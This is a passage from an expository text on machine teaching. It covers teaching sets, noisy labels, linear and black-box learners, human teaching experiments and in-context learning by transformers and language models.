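Suppose that somebody mislabels 11001 as positive in the lesson for "not v1, and v2, and v5". The five examples then fit exactly one conjunction, "v2 and v5", which is wrong on 4 of the 32 instances. The learner sees a complete and consistent lesson. These are the results of flipping each label in turn:

| Flipped label | Conjunctions that fit all five examples |
|---|---|
| 01001, now negative | 24, without the target |
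| 01111, now negative | 3, without the target |
| 11001, now positive | only "v2 and v5" |
| 00001, now positive | only "not v1, and v5" |
| 01000, now positive | only "not v1, and v2" |

None of the five errors produces a contradiction, and neither does any single wrong label in a smallest teaching set. Each example in such a set eliminates some rule that all the other examples allow, because otherwise the teacher could leave that example out. That rule agrees with the target on all the other examples and disagrees on this one. If this label is wrong, the rule therefore fits the whole set, and the learner cannot detect the error.

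#### Redundant teaching sets

To make one wrong label detectable, the teacher must choose examples so that every rival rule contradicts at least two of the correct labels. If one label is then wrong, each rival still contradicts at least one of the others, and the target contradicts the wrong one. No rule fits all the labels, so the learner can detect the error.

For the running conjunction, this takes ten examples, twice the usual number. The teacher shows all four positive instances and, for each of the three requirements, two negative instances that break only that requirement. A wrong conjunction that rejects any of the positive instances rejects at least two. A wrong conjunction that accepts all four must lack one of the target's requirements, so it accepts both negative instances that break only that requirement. Nine examples are too few because each of the five close rivals that ruled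 out a four-example lesson must now be contradicted by two examples, and no example contradicts more than one of them.

Each rival rule must contradict more labels for the learner to correct errors than to detect them. To correct errors, the learner picks the rule that contradicts the fewest labels. If up to e labels may be wrong, every rival must contradict the true labels of at least 2e + 1 examples. The errors can remove at most e of these contradictions, so each rival still contradicts at least e + 1 of the given labels, while the target contradicts at most e.

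This is impossible for the conjunction class even when e = 1, as long as each instance appears only once. The target and "the target plus v3" differ on just two instances, 01001 and 01011. If somebody labels all 32 instances and gets only 01001 wrong, the target, "the target plus v3" and "the target plus v4" each contradict one label, so the learner has no way to choose between them.

For thresholds, a wrong label can be impossible even to detect. The rules "at least 60" and "at least 61" differ only on the number 60, so if somebody mislabels 60, nobody can detect the mistake from the other 99 labels. The damage is small, though, because the learner is wrong only about 60, and in this class the hardest errors to detect are those that lead the learner to a rule almost the same as the correct one.

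#### Repeating the same example

Asking for the same label several times helps when errors are slips that occur independently each time, but not when the person giving the label is mistaken about the instance. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five labels in the conjunction lesson are right is 59%. Taking a majority vote of three labels per instance raises this to 87%. Using five labels per instance raises it to 96%, but increases the lesson from 5 examples to 25.

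Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, go a step further and drop the idea that each instance has one correct label. In their model, an instance is positive with some probability, like a weighted coin, and the learner has to estimate that probability. The teacher chooses the instances but has no control over the labels that come out. To teach one such probability to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, the teacher needs

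(1 / (2ε²)) · ln(2/δ)

labels of the same instance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 185. A learner who collected labels alone would need just as many, so the teacher's knowledge of the true probability is worth nothing here.

The teacher becomes useful if the learner knows it is being taught. The teacher can then watch the running average and stop as soon as it is within ε/2 of the true probability, and the learner takes the stop as a sign that the current average is about right. Walsh and Goschin show that the expected number of labels then grows in proportion to 1/ε, not 1/ε². Their derivation assumes normally distributed noise and treats time as continuous, but simulated coin tosses gave the same pattern. As in the cooperative models, the learner draws information from the teacher's behaviour, so a learner that stopped receiving labels for an unrelated reason would draw the wrong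 conclusion.

All these repairs need a learner that can keep a rule after it contradicts a label, which a consistent learner never does. *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014) called this noise-tolerant kind of teaching extremely important in practice but much less understood in theory than the classical kind. Counting agreements between rules and labels also helps when the labels are right but the learner misapplies the rules. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) analyses this problem.

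### Learners with a bias of their own

Few practical algorithms pick an arbitrary consistent rule. A *largest-margin* learner puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Given 40 as a negative example and 79 as a positive one, it puts the boundary halfway between them, at 59.5, and outputs "at least 60". The two examples are far from a teaching set, because they are consistent with 39 thresholds, from 41 to 79. Any two numbers on opposite sides of 59.5 and equally far from it have the same effect, even 19 and 100.

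The lesson with 40 and 79 is not a characteristic sample, though, so adding another correct example, such as 50 labelled negative, would move the boundary.

To teach a threshold on a continuous line with finitely many examples, the teacher has to use the learner's bias. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) points out that no finite set of examples works for every consistent learner, because infinitely many thresholds fit between the closest negative and positive examples. For a largest-margin learner, two examples are enough, one on each side of the target threshold and equally far from it.

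#### Linear learners

Liu and Zhu worked out the number of examples for three standard *linear learners*. A linear learner multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results together with an offset. For a yes/no rule, it labels the instance positive if the total is above zero. Writing w for the list of weights, the learner chooses the weights and the offset that minimize

(sum of the losses on the examples) + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

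The loss measures how badly the weights fit an example, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. λ sets how strongly the learner penalizes large weights. The three learners differ in their loss. *Ridge regression* predicts numbers and uses the squared error. A *support vector machine* (SVM) has zero loss on examples on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. *Logistic regression* predicts the probability of a positive label.

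| Learner | Examples to teach the boundary | Examples to teach the exact weights |
|---|---|---|
| ridge regression | – | 2 |
| support vector machine | 2 | 2 · ⌈λ‖w‖² / 2⌉ |
| logistic regression | 2 | 2 · ⌈λ‖w‖² / 0.557⌉ |

The figures apply when at least one target weight is not zero. The two formulas may each give a value that is one too high, because Liu and Zhu's upper and lower bounds can differ by one after rounding.

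Teaching the exact weights takes more examples because the preference for small weights shrinks them towards zero, and each example can offset only a limited amount of that shrinkage. Suppose an SVM has a single feature, and the target has its boundary at 59.5 and a weight of 2. With λ = 1, the teacher has to show 59 (negative) and 60 (positive) twice each, because one copy of each would give a weight of only 1. With λ = 10, the teacher needs 20 copies of each. For a consistent learner, copies after the first would make no difference.

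The number of features is not in the table because two points are enough to specify a flat boundary, the one halfway between them, however many features there are. By contrast, the VC dimension of linear rules with an offset is one more than the number of features.

Ridge regression can even require a false example. Suppose the target is a line through the origin with slope 2, and the learner has no offset and uses λ = 1. From one example (x, y), it computes the slope xy/(x² + λ). The true example x = 2, y = 4 gives a slope of 8/5 = 1.6, because the learner shrinks its estimate. To produce a slope of 2 with x = 2, the teacher has to show y = 5 instead of 4. A learner that fitted this false example exactly would get a slope of 2.5.

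The teacher can compensate like this only if it knows the algorithm and the value of λ. If λ were 3 instead of 1, the same example would produce a slope of about 1.43. Liu and Zhu add that an attacker who tampers with a spam filter's training data has the same task as the teacher, but with a harmful target. The teaching dimension then measures how hard it is to corrupt the filter.

#### Neural networks

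For neural networks, the closest counterpart to a teaching set is a *distilled* dataset, a small artificial training set constructed so that a network trained on it performs about as well as one trained on the original data. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026) analyses distillation for tasks in which the answer depends on only a few directions in a space of many features, and shows that distilled examples can encode those directions efficiently. Such a result limits, with high probability, the error of a network trained in a particular way. Unlike a teaching set, the distilled examples do not have to eliminate the other rules that the network could represent.

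### A teacher who does not know the learner

*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) shows why a teacher who doesn't know the hypothesis class can't rely on showing examples near the true boundary. In the paper's example, each instance has several numerical features, and the target is positive when all of them are positive. The learner applies a threshold to only one feature, and the teacher doesn't know which.

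With three features, the positive instances are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1). The negative instances are the same triples with minus signs. A learner who looks at the first feature needs only (1, 2, 3) and (-1, -2, -3), the two instances closest to zero on that feature. A different pair is closest to zero on each of the other two features. If the teacher leaves out (1, 2, 3), a learner who uses the first feature can set its threshold at 1.5 and get that instance wrong. So the teacher has to show all six instances, although each possible learner needs only two.

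The same happens with any number of features. For a class with VC dimension d and a permitted error of ε, Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that a fixed set needs on the order of d/ε examples in the worst case. Random draws need at most a logarithmic factor more. A teacher who knows neither the class nor how the learner is doing may therefore have no real advantage over random draws.

#### Watching the learner's mistakes

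The teacher can do much better by giving the examples in stages and testing the learner in between. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the teacher can test the learner's current rule on any instance but cannot see how the rule works. The number of examples is then at most proportional to t · d · log²(d/ε), where t is the size of the smallest teaching set for the target in the learner's unknown class. With d = 1, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the size of a fixed set by 100 but multiplies this bound by only 4.

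The teacher gives each of the m instances a starting weight of 1/m and a random limit. In every round, the teacher tests the learner on all the instances. If the weights of the instances it got wrong add up to less than 1, the teacher keeps doubling those weights until their sum is at least 1. Whenever an instance's weight passes its limit, the teacher shows the learner that instance with its label. Instances that the learner keeps getting wrong are the most likely to become examples.

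The number of doublings is limited even though the teacher doesn't know the smallest teaching set. Any wrong rule mislabels at least one of the t instances in that set, so each doubling raises the weight of at least one of them. No weight can rise above 2, so the weight of each of the t instances can double at most log₂(2m) times. There are therefore at most t · log₂(2m) doublings, and each adds at most 1 to the sum of all the weights.

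The teacher draws the random limits so that the chance of showing an instance is at most ln(N/δ) times its final weight, where N is the number of rules in the class, or an upper bound on it. The expected number of examples is then at most

(1 + t · log₂(2m)) · ln(N/δ)

and with probability at least 1 − δ, every wrong rule that the learner proposes is gone by the end of the round.

For thresholds on the numbers 1 to 100, with t = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 124 examples, so the teacher may as well show all 100 numbers. For a million numbers, the bound is about 720 examples, which is far fewer than a million, but a teacher who knew the class would need only two.

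In a test on 4,000 artificial points arranged in two crescents, the method selected 19 examples for an SVM. When the SVM trained on all the points, its boundary depended on 123 of them. From 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the method selected 4,445. Dasgupta and colleagues also ran it on a convolutional neural network that classified pictures of clothing. They stopped each run once the learner was within 0.01 of the accuracy it reached with the full data, so the selected sets reproduce the learner's accuracy but not necessarily its exact rule. In the two image tests, even full training left some errors on the training images, so the theorem does not strictly cover those tests.

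#### The cost of testing

This takes a lot of testing, because the teacher tries every instance in every round. Some of that is unavoidable. Suppose the target labels everything negative, and the learner considers only one other rule, which labels a single instance positive, but the teacher doesn't know which instance. One example would be enough to teach the target, but the teacher has to test or show every instance to be sure of finding the right one. This much testing is tolerable when the learner is software, but a human learner would have to answer questions about every instance after each batch of examples.

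A learner that can report its uncertainty makes the task easier. The teacher goes through the instances in random order and asks the learner whether all the rules it still considers agree on the label. If they don't, the teacher gives the label. For the rule "at least 60", the teacher labels a number below 60 only if no number between it and 60 has come up before, and a number from 60 up only if no smaller number in that range has. The teacher labels an average of nine of the hundred numbers, or about 27 of a million if the threshold is in the middle.

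#### A teacher who is slightly wrong about the learner

Most real teachers know something about their learners, but not everything. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, study a teacher who misjudges how plausible the learner finds each rule at the start. Let δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far the teacher's estimates are off in the two directions. Devidze and colleagues prove that a lesson designed for an error of ε then results in an error of at most

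ε · (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

Small misjudgements of this kind do little harm. For example, if the teacher aims for an error of 5% and both measures are 0.1, the learner's error is at most 6.1%, and the lesson is no longer than a fully informed teacher would need for an error of 4.1%.

### One lesson for several learners

A teacher may know every learner and still have to give them all the same examples, as in a classroom. If the learners are consistent but have different hypothesis classes, the teacher can combine their teaching sets, which takes up to kt examples for k learners who need t each. The combined set works because extra correctly labelled examples never mislead a consistent learner.

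When learners have different biases, examples that teach one may fail to teach another. *No Learner Left Behind* (Zhu, Liu and Lopes, 2017) considers two ridge regression learners with different values of λ. Given the same examples, each learner computes its slope by dividing the sum of xy by λ plus the sum of x². Because λ differs, the two slopes can't be equal unless both are zero. No finite set of examples can therefore teach both learners the same non-zero slope exactly, although one example is enough to teach either alone.

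The teacher can still get every learner close. If each slope may be off by at most τ, and no example has an x beyond 1 in either direction, the number of examples needed is

(λmax − λmin) · |slope| / (2τ) − (λmin + λmax) / 2

rounded up, and at least 1. For a slope of 2, values of λ from 1 to 3, and τ = 0.1, this gives 18 examples. The teacher shows x = 1 with y ≈ 2.22 eighteen times. The learner with λ = 1 ends up at 2.1, and the one with λ = 3 at 1.9. Everyone else lands in between, so the cost depends on how different the learners are and not on how many there are.

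Zhu and colleagues also let the teacher split the class into groups and give each group its own lesson. In the example above, if there are learners with every value of λ from 1 to 3, the split that needs the fewest examples has seven groups of similar learners. Each group needs only one example, so the total is seven instead of 18. Teaching each learner individually would take one example per learner, which is more than the seven groups need once there are eight or more learners.

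## How people choose and interpret examples

The shortest lesson for a threshold is the two instances immediately on either side of it. *How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, 2011) tested whether people teach this way by asking 31 people to teach a robot which objects it could pick up with one hand.

### Starting far from the boundary

Each participant first placed photographs of food, furniture, animals and other things along a ruler, with a building at one end and a toothbrush at the other, and labelled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then held photographs up to the robot one at a time and told it each label, using as few photographs as they felt necessary. The robot turned its gaze towards movement but, unknown to the participants, learned nothing.

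None of the 31 people began near their own boundary between graspable and ungraspable objects. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else. The average lesson had about eight examples, although two are enough for a consistent learner who considers only thresholds along the ruler. By a rough classification, 14 people started at the two ends and worked inwards, 14 moved along the ruler in one direction, and 3 showed only graspable objects. Those three, who were free to use their own words, explained to the robot why the objects were graspable.

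Most participants said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples. Khan and colleagues suggest this might be sensible because people may have assumed, perhaps without realizing it, that the robot noticed many features of each object and could pick the wrong feature.

In their model, each object has d features with values from 0 to 1, and the target is "the first feature is at least 1/2". The learner considers thresholds on any single feature and picks one at random from the version space. The teacher shows a positive example with value a on the first feature and a negative one with value b. On each irrelevant feature, the thresholds that lie between the two examples also survive. If c is the total length of these irrelevant intervals, the learner's expected error is

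[(1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

and the best choice is a = (1 + √(c² + 2c) − c)/2, with b = 1 − a.

With no irrelevant features, c is 0 and the best pair is at the boundary. With ten features, c is 3 on average, and the best values are 0.94 and 0.06. A pair at the boundary would then leave almost no thresholds on the relevant feature, so the learner would nearly always pick an irrelevant feature and be wrong half the time. Further examples rule out the irrelevant features, because their values rarely fit the labels, and the best pair moves towards the boundary, reaching about 0.61 and 0.39 for the seventh and eighth examples.

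In the model, a lesson's quality depends on the learner's error at every step, whereas the teaching dimension counts only the examples needed to identify the rule. But starting at the extremes helps only modestly. With ten features, the expected error is 44% after the best first pair and 50% after a pair at the boundary. In addition, 17 of the 31 people used one of the other two strategies, which the model doesn't explain. Khan and colleagues predicted that people would start at the boundary if the objects had no irrelevant features, but left testing this to future work.

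### Guidance for human teachers

People rarely find the best lesson for a conjunction either, but they do better with instructions. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, recruited 160 people online to teach a simulated robot to recognize a type of cartoon face. The faces had 8 or 16 yes/no features. An "angry face", for example, was any face with raised outer brow ends and a downturned mouth. Participants knew the target and could build any face, then either show it to the robot with its label or test the robot on it. The robot answered "Not sure" unless every rule in its version space agreed.

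Half the participants received no advice but were promised a bonus for training the best robot with the fewest examples. The others received step-by-step instructions for Goldman and Kearns's method, which told them to show two positive examples and then the negative ones. For each negative example, they were told to change one feature that mattered, show the face and then change the feature back.

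| | No guidance | Step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|
| lessons that left only the target | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| lessons that did so with the fewest examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| robot's average accuracy once the lesson reached the minimum length | 39% | 82% |

Only 17 of the 80 guided participants followed the steps perfectly, although 57 reported no problems. The negative examples caused most of the trouble, because people had to remember the original face and which features they had already changed. Cakmak and Thomaz attribute this to limited memory and attention, and suggest that the robot take over that part. They had already proposed in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (2011) that teacher and learner share the choice of examples. For the running conjunction, the teacher would show two positive examples and the learner would then ask about v1, v2 and v5 in turn, which still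 takes only five labels.

For many learners, nobody knows an optimal method that a person could follow, so Cakmak and Thomaz also tried looser advice, which was to vary the positive examples as much as possible and choose negative examples that are almost positive. With the faces, 40 further participants who got this advice did better than people who got none, but worse than those who had the steps. Some didn't know how many faces to show.

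The looser advice also helped with a learner that gives each new instance the label of the most similar example. In an experiment with 40 people and photographs of polar bears and other animals, the advice improved accuracy after the first five examples, but final accuracy was close to perfect with or without it. In another, 40 people drew the Greek letter alpha and other shapes with a mouse, and those given the advice reached higher final accuracy.

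Many of the unguided participants in Cakmak and Thomaz's study changed one feature at a time, which makes sense if the learner is a person who can't keep track of many changes at once. Cakmak and Thomaz don't conclude that people are bad teachers, since the same lesson might be optimal for some other learner.

### Pedagogical sampling

The robot in these experiments ignored the reason why it received an example. A human learner may take that reason into account. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe such teaching with a pair of equations for a rule h and a set of labelled examples d:

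P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

The sign ∝ means the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1. In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that make the learner believe in the target. The second is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows the teacher chooses examples this way, where P(h) is the learner's belief in h before seeing the examples. α controls how strongly the teacher prefers the best examples. When α is 0, the teacher is equally likely to choose any correct example, and as α grows, the teacher comes to choose only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout.

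The size principle also depends on where the examples come from, but it assumes they are drawn at random from the rule's positive instances. *Showing versus Doing* illustrates the difference between random and deliberately chosen examples with two sets of even numbers, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. Random draws with replacement from a finite list produce both equally often, but the second set rules out far more alternatives.

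Each equation depends on the other. To solve them, one can start with a teacher who picks correct examples at random, work out what the learner would believe, work out which examples the teacher would then choose, and repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose there are four equally plausible rules for the numbers 1 to 3: "nothing is positive", "only 1", "only 2" and "only 3". The teacher gives one example. If the teacher picks it at random, a learner who hears that 1 is negative gives each of the three remaining rules a probability of 1/3. A learner who hears that 2 is positive is certain that the rule is "only 2".

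A teacher whose target is "only 2" can therefore choose between examples that give the target probabilities of 1/3, 1 and 1/3. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The table shows the result for all four targets:

| Target | 1 negative | 2 negative | 3 negative | the positive number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing is positive | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |
| only 1 | – | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
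| only 2 | 1/5 | – | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| only 3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | – | 3/5 |

If the learner hears that 1 is negative, the first column gives "nothing is positive" a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/5 + 1/5) = 5/11, or 45%. Further rounds raise this to 50%, where it stays. With a very large α, the teacher of "only 2" would always show the number 2, and the learner would be certain that nothing is positive. Recursive teaching leads to the same conclusion, but in this model the learner can also be less than certain of it.

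### Taught examples and random ones

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on three kinds of rules. In the first experiment, 73 students played a game with rectangles hidden on a board. Eighteen of them began as teachers, who saw the rectangle and chose points to label. In trials with two points, they mostly placed positive points in the corners and negative points just outside the edges. Relative to the area available, the corners received 87% of the positive points, and the zone nearest the rectangle received 97% of the negative points.

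All the students then guessed rectangles from two labelled points. Those who believed a teacher had chosen two positive points drew a rectangle with the points near its corners. Students without a teacher showed no such tendency. However, they had picked the points themselves, so the two groups didn't see the same examples.

The teachers in this game chose examples at the boundary from the start, unlike the people who taught the robot. Khan and colleagues would predict this difference, because a learner who knows that the rule is a rectangle has no irrelevant features to consider. The sharpness of the boundary could also matter, since graspability, the property taught to the robot, is blurry. Shafto and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Avrahami and others in which people taught categories of shapes that were hard to tell apart. Those teachers preferred positive examples away from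 the boundary, and the model reproduces this preference if the learner sometimes misperceives a shape.

Cakmak and Thomaz point out that an earlier version of the rectangle game compared people's choices with the best examples for a fixed number of points, not with the best lesson overall. The game therefore doesn't show that people find the shortest complete lesson.

The second experiment separates the examples from the learner's beliefs about them. Shafto and colleagues showed 28 students 27 cards with lines on them, most of medium length and a few shorter or longer. The students had to choose three cards to teach somebody how the lengths varied. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long line. A random draw would most often give three medium ones.

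Another 84 people saw three cards and judged which other lines belonged to the same category. Some saw cards that a student had chosen, and others saw random ones. Independently of this, some heard that a teacher had picked the cards, and others that they were random. Believing that a teacher had picked the cards made people accept a narrower range of lengths, as the model predicts, because a helpful teacher would have chosen cards showing the extremes. The narrowest judgements came from people who saw random cards but believed that a teacher had chosen them, because they took three rather similar lines to cover the whole range.

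In the third experiment, 86 students taught and learned which of three features switched on which others. The teachers' pairs of demonstrations correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or more. In one test, learners saw someone switch on the same feature twice, and all three features came on both times. That feature might switch on both of the others directly, as a common cause, or it might start a chain in which it switches on a second feature, which switches on the third. A helpful teacher of the chain would have switched on the middle feature in the second demonstration, and learners who thought the person was teaching did favour the common cause. Those who thought the person was only exploring showed no clear preference.

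Learners who had first taught showed all four effects the model predicts for this experiment, while the others showed only two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that it is demanding to reason about what a teacher thinks a learner will think, and that people who have taught can instead remember which examples they would have used.

#### Choosing from positive examples only

In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 adults to teach invented species of aliens that varied gradually between two extremes. When participants could show only one alien, they chose the midpoint most often, in 26% of trials, but their choices overall were not reliably closer to the middle than random ones. When they could show two, they most often chose the two extremes, and when they could show three, they most often chose the extremes and the midpoint.

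Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with several criteria for picking images, using neural networks to measure how similar the images were. Picking the most typical images one by one predicted people's choices poorly. Picking a set in which every alien was close to at least one example predicted them better, as did combining this with a preference for examples that differed from each other. The task had no rival species and no learner, so it can't show how well these choices would teach.

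Learners may also get information from how a teacher's examples relate to each other. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught text patterns called regular expressions by giving strings that did or did not match. Their examples came in clusters rather than resembling independent draws, and the clusters could make learning much easier.

### When a helpful teacher leaves something out

A learner who draws conclusions from what the teacher did *not* show can go wrong when the teacher leaves something out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested this with 85 children aged four to six and a toy made of pipes. The toy could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed mirror image, but none of this was obvious from looking at it. An experimenter introduced the toy in one of four ways and then let the child play:

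| What the child saw first | Different kinds of action | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a deliberate demonstration of the squeak | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| the same demonstration, broken off by an interruption | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| a squeak that seemed accidental | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| no squeak | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The most informative comparison is with the interrupted demonstration, in which the experimenter used the same words and actions but then remembered something she had to write down. These children had reason to think she might have shown them more, and they found almost twice as many of the other functions.

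Bonawitz and colleagues regard the children's behaviour as rational. A helpful teacher who knew of four functions would have shown all four, so a full demonstration of one suggests there are no others. The children were wrong only because the experimenter had deliberately withheld the other three.

A second experiment, with 64 children, shows that the teacher doesn't have to address the learner directly. Children who received the demonstration themselves found 0.50 other functions on average, and those who overheard it being given to another child found 0.75. The average was 1.31 when the experimenter gave the demonstration to a parent and 1.00 when she just made the toy squeak for her own pleasure. Bonawitz and colleagues think the children expected a teacher to choose the same demonstration for another child as for them, but not for an adult. They can't fully rule out that the children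 paid less attention when the pupil was a parent, although these children learned the squeak just as well.

Whether the loss is worth it depends on how much the teacher can show. A teacher who shows all four functions leaves children little to discover, but no teacher can demonstrate a function that is still unknown. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that teachers could sometimes let children explore first.

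### Which assumption people make

Both the benefits and the risks depend on what learners believe about the source of their examples. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes a word-learning experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which matched examples came either from someone who knew the word's meaning or from someone who didn't. Learners tended to generalize differently in the two cases.

People's beliefs about how examples were chosen affect how much they gain from varied examples. If a mouse and a whale share some property, it probably extends to more mammals than if two kinds of mouse share it. According to *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, the effect of variety was strong when people believed that someone had deliberately picked the examples from within the category, and weaker when they believed the examples were random. Most of the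 difference came from the similar examples, because people who thought someone had picked two similar cases on purpose were more inclined to limit the property to cases like those.

But people don't apply such assumptions reliably. Fernbach (2006) found in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* that people followed the size principle more often when they knew the examples came from within the category, but still not consistently.

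Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling assumptions in inductive generalization*, allow for learners who only partly trust their examples. Such a learner assumes that each positive example is a draw from the rule's positive instances with probability θ, and otherwise a draw from all instances that happened to be positive. If |X| is the number of all instances and |h| the number that the rule labels positive, each positive example then has the probability

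P(x | h) = (1 − θ) / |X| + θ / |h|

Navarro and colleagues illustrate why partial trust can be reasonable by describing somebody who tries four Australian beers, all with about 4.6% alcohol. If these were independent draws from all the beers in the world, they would be good evidence that beer is always about that strong. But two of the four are the same brand, and all of them come from the same country, so they are weaker evidence than four independent draws would be.

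In two experiments, most people behaved as if θ lay between 0 and 1, with large differences from person to person. The pattern of the examples also affected θ. Changing the story about where the examples came from did not change how people generalized, although it did in the experiments with lines and words.

These differences make it hard for a teacher to rely on positive examples alone. If the target is "at least 60", five positive examples raise its odds over "at least 1" by a factor of 86 for a learner with θ = 1, by a factor of 15 with θ = 0.5, and not at all with θ = 0. The negative example 59 rules out "at least 1" whatever the learner's θ.

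## Language models as learners from a few examples

A language model can also pick up a rule from labelled examples. Someone types the examples into the prompt, followed by an unlabelled instance, and the model continues the text with a label. This is called *in-context learning*. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) stresses that it does not change the model's parameters, the numbers fixed during training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining.

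A teacher would need a language model's hypothesis class to find a teaching set for it, and nobody can write that class down. The model's parameters describe how to compute the next piece of text, not which rules are possible, and the model can predict labels without settling on any rule. Assuming that every program is possible doesn't help because, as *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out, infinitely many programs then fit any finite set of examples. Whether the examples teach the intended rule would depend on which of those programs the model prefers. A preference for short programs would be easy to write down, but a language model's preferences come from its training, and nobody has a list of them. Repeatedly asking the model for a rule gives only a rough idea of its preferences after one particular prompt.

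These preferences may also depend on how the examples are written. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same rule to a new grid. Language models usually receive the colours as digits from 0 to 9. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". In two runs on a public set of ARC puzzles, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 77% and 81% with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. A learner with a fixed order of preference among rules for coloured grids would have done equally well with digits and with symbols.

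### Transformers trained on a known class

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch on a class they choose. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, did this with transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. For each training sequence, they drew a rule from the class, labelled a series of random instances with it, and trained the network to predict each label from the examples before it. Because the rule changed with every sequence, the network had to find a method for learning any rule in the class instead of memorizing one.

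The table shows how often the trained networks labelled the last instance in a sequence correctly. The comparison is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives an instance the label of the most similar earlier examples.

| Class | Features | Instances in the sequence | Transformer | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conjunctions | 28 | 70 | 100% | 81% |
| up to three conjunctions joined by "or" | 28 | 100 | 95% | 80% |
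| majority vote of some of the features | 28 | 100 | 92% | 68% |
| parity of 2 features | 10 | 140 | 54% | 82% |
| parity of any number of features | 20 | 140 | 51% | 49% |

A parity rule labels an instance positive if it has an odd number of the features in a fixed set. The transformers did little better than guessing on parities, although a known algorithm can learn them from the same number of examples.

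Bhattamishra and colleagues then put a smallest teaching set for the target at the start of every sequence. Their conjunctions had 8.4 requirements on average, and a teaching set needs two more examples than there are requirements, so about ten. Transformers trained on these sequences labelled almost every later instance correctly. Teaching sets also worked for parities of a few features, for which random examples had been almost useless.

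The networks may not have identified the rules by eliminating rival ones. For a parity of exactly two features, a teacher can show two instances that each have only one of the relevant features, which nearly reveals the rule. A learner that has seen many lessons on conjunctions can work out the requirements from the two positive examples and ignore the negative ones. Training on helpful lessons can thus produce a learner that relies on examples being chosen to help it, much like the learner in recursive teaching.

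Swapping the two kinds of sequences supports this reading. A transformer trained on teaching sets did badly on random examples. One trained on random examples could not make use of a teaching set and needed more examples before it predicted well. Any consistent learner for conjunctions would have known the target after seeing the teaching set, so this network was not such a learner, even though it had reached 100% accuracy on random examples. When Bhattamishra and colleagues trained a network on an even mixture of both kinds, it did nearly as well as possible on either.

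Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested ready-made language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on conjunctions, presented as rows of zeros and ones with no hint about the class. With up to seven features, all the models did at least as well as the nearest-neighbour method, and with 15, GPT-4 still did slightly better. The researchers say they don't know what method the models used.

How well a set of examples teaches a rule depends on the learner's method. Goldman and Kearns's five examples for the running target (01001 and 01111, positive, and 11001, 00001 and 01000, negative) are enough for a consistent learner of conjunctions to identify the target exactly. A nearest-neighbour learner given the same examples mislabels 7 of the 32 instances, namely all the negative ones that have both v3 and v4. For example, it labels 11111 positive because that instance differs from the positive example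 01111 in one feature and from every negative example in at least two. A learner that labelled everything negative would make only four mistakes.

### Predicting labels without finding the rule

GPT-4 and Llama 2 are long out of date, and their test measured only predictions. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) also asked models to state the rule. Each instance had seven or eight attributes with the values low, medium or high. Each rule placed conditions on up to four attributes and required an instance to meet all of the conditions, any of them, or at least a certain number. Every prompt contained 100 or 200 labelled examples, and Liu and colleagues checked that only one rule in the class fit them all.

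Four open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral Small families labelled 67% to 83% of new instances correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The rules they stated were less accurate, at 50% to 63%, and were almost never entirely right. The models typically named about seven attributes as relevant, nearly all of them.

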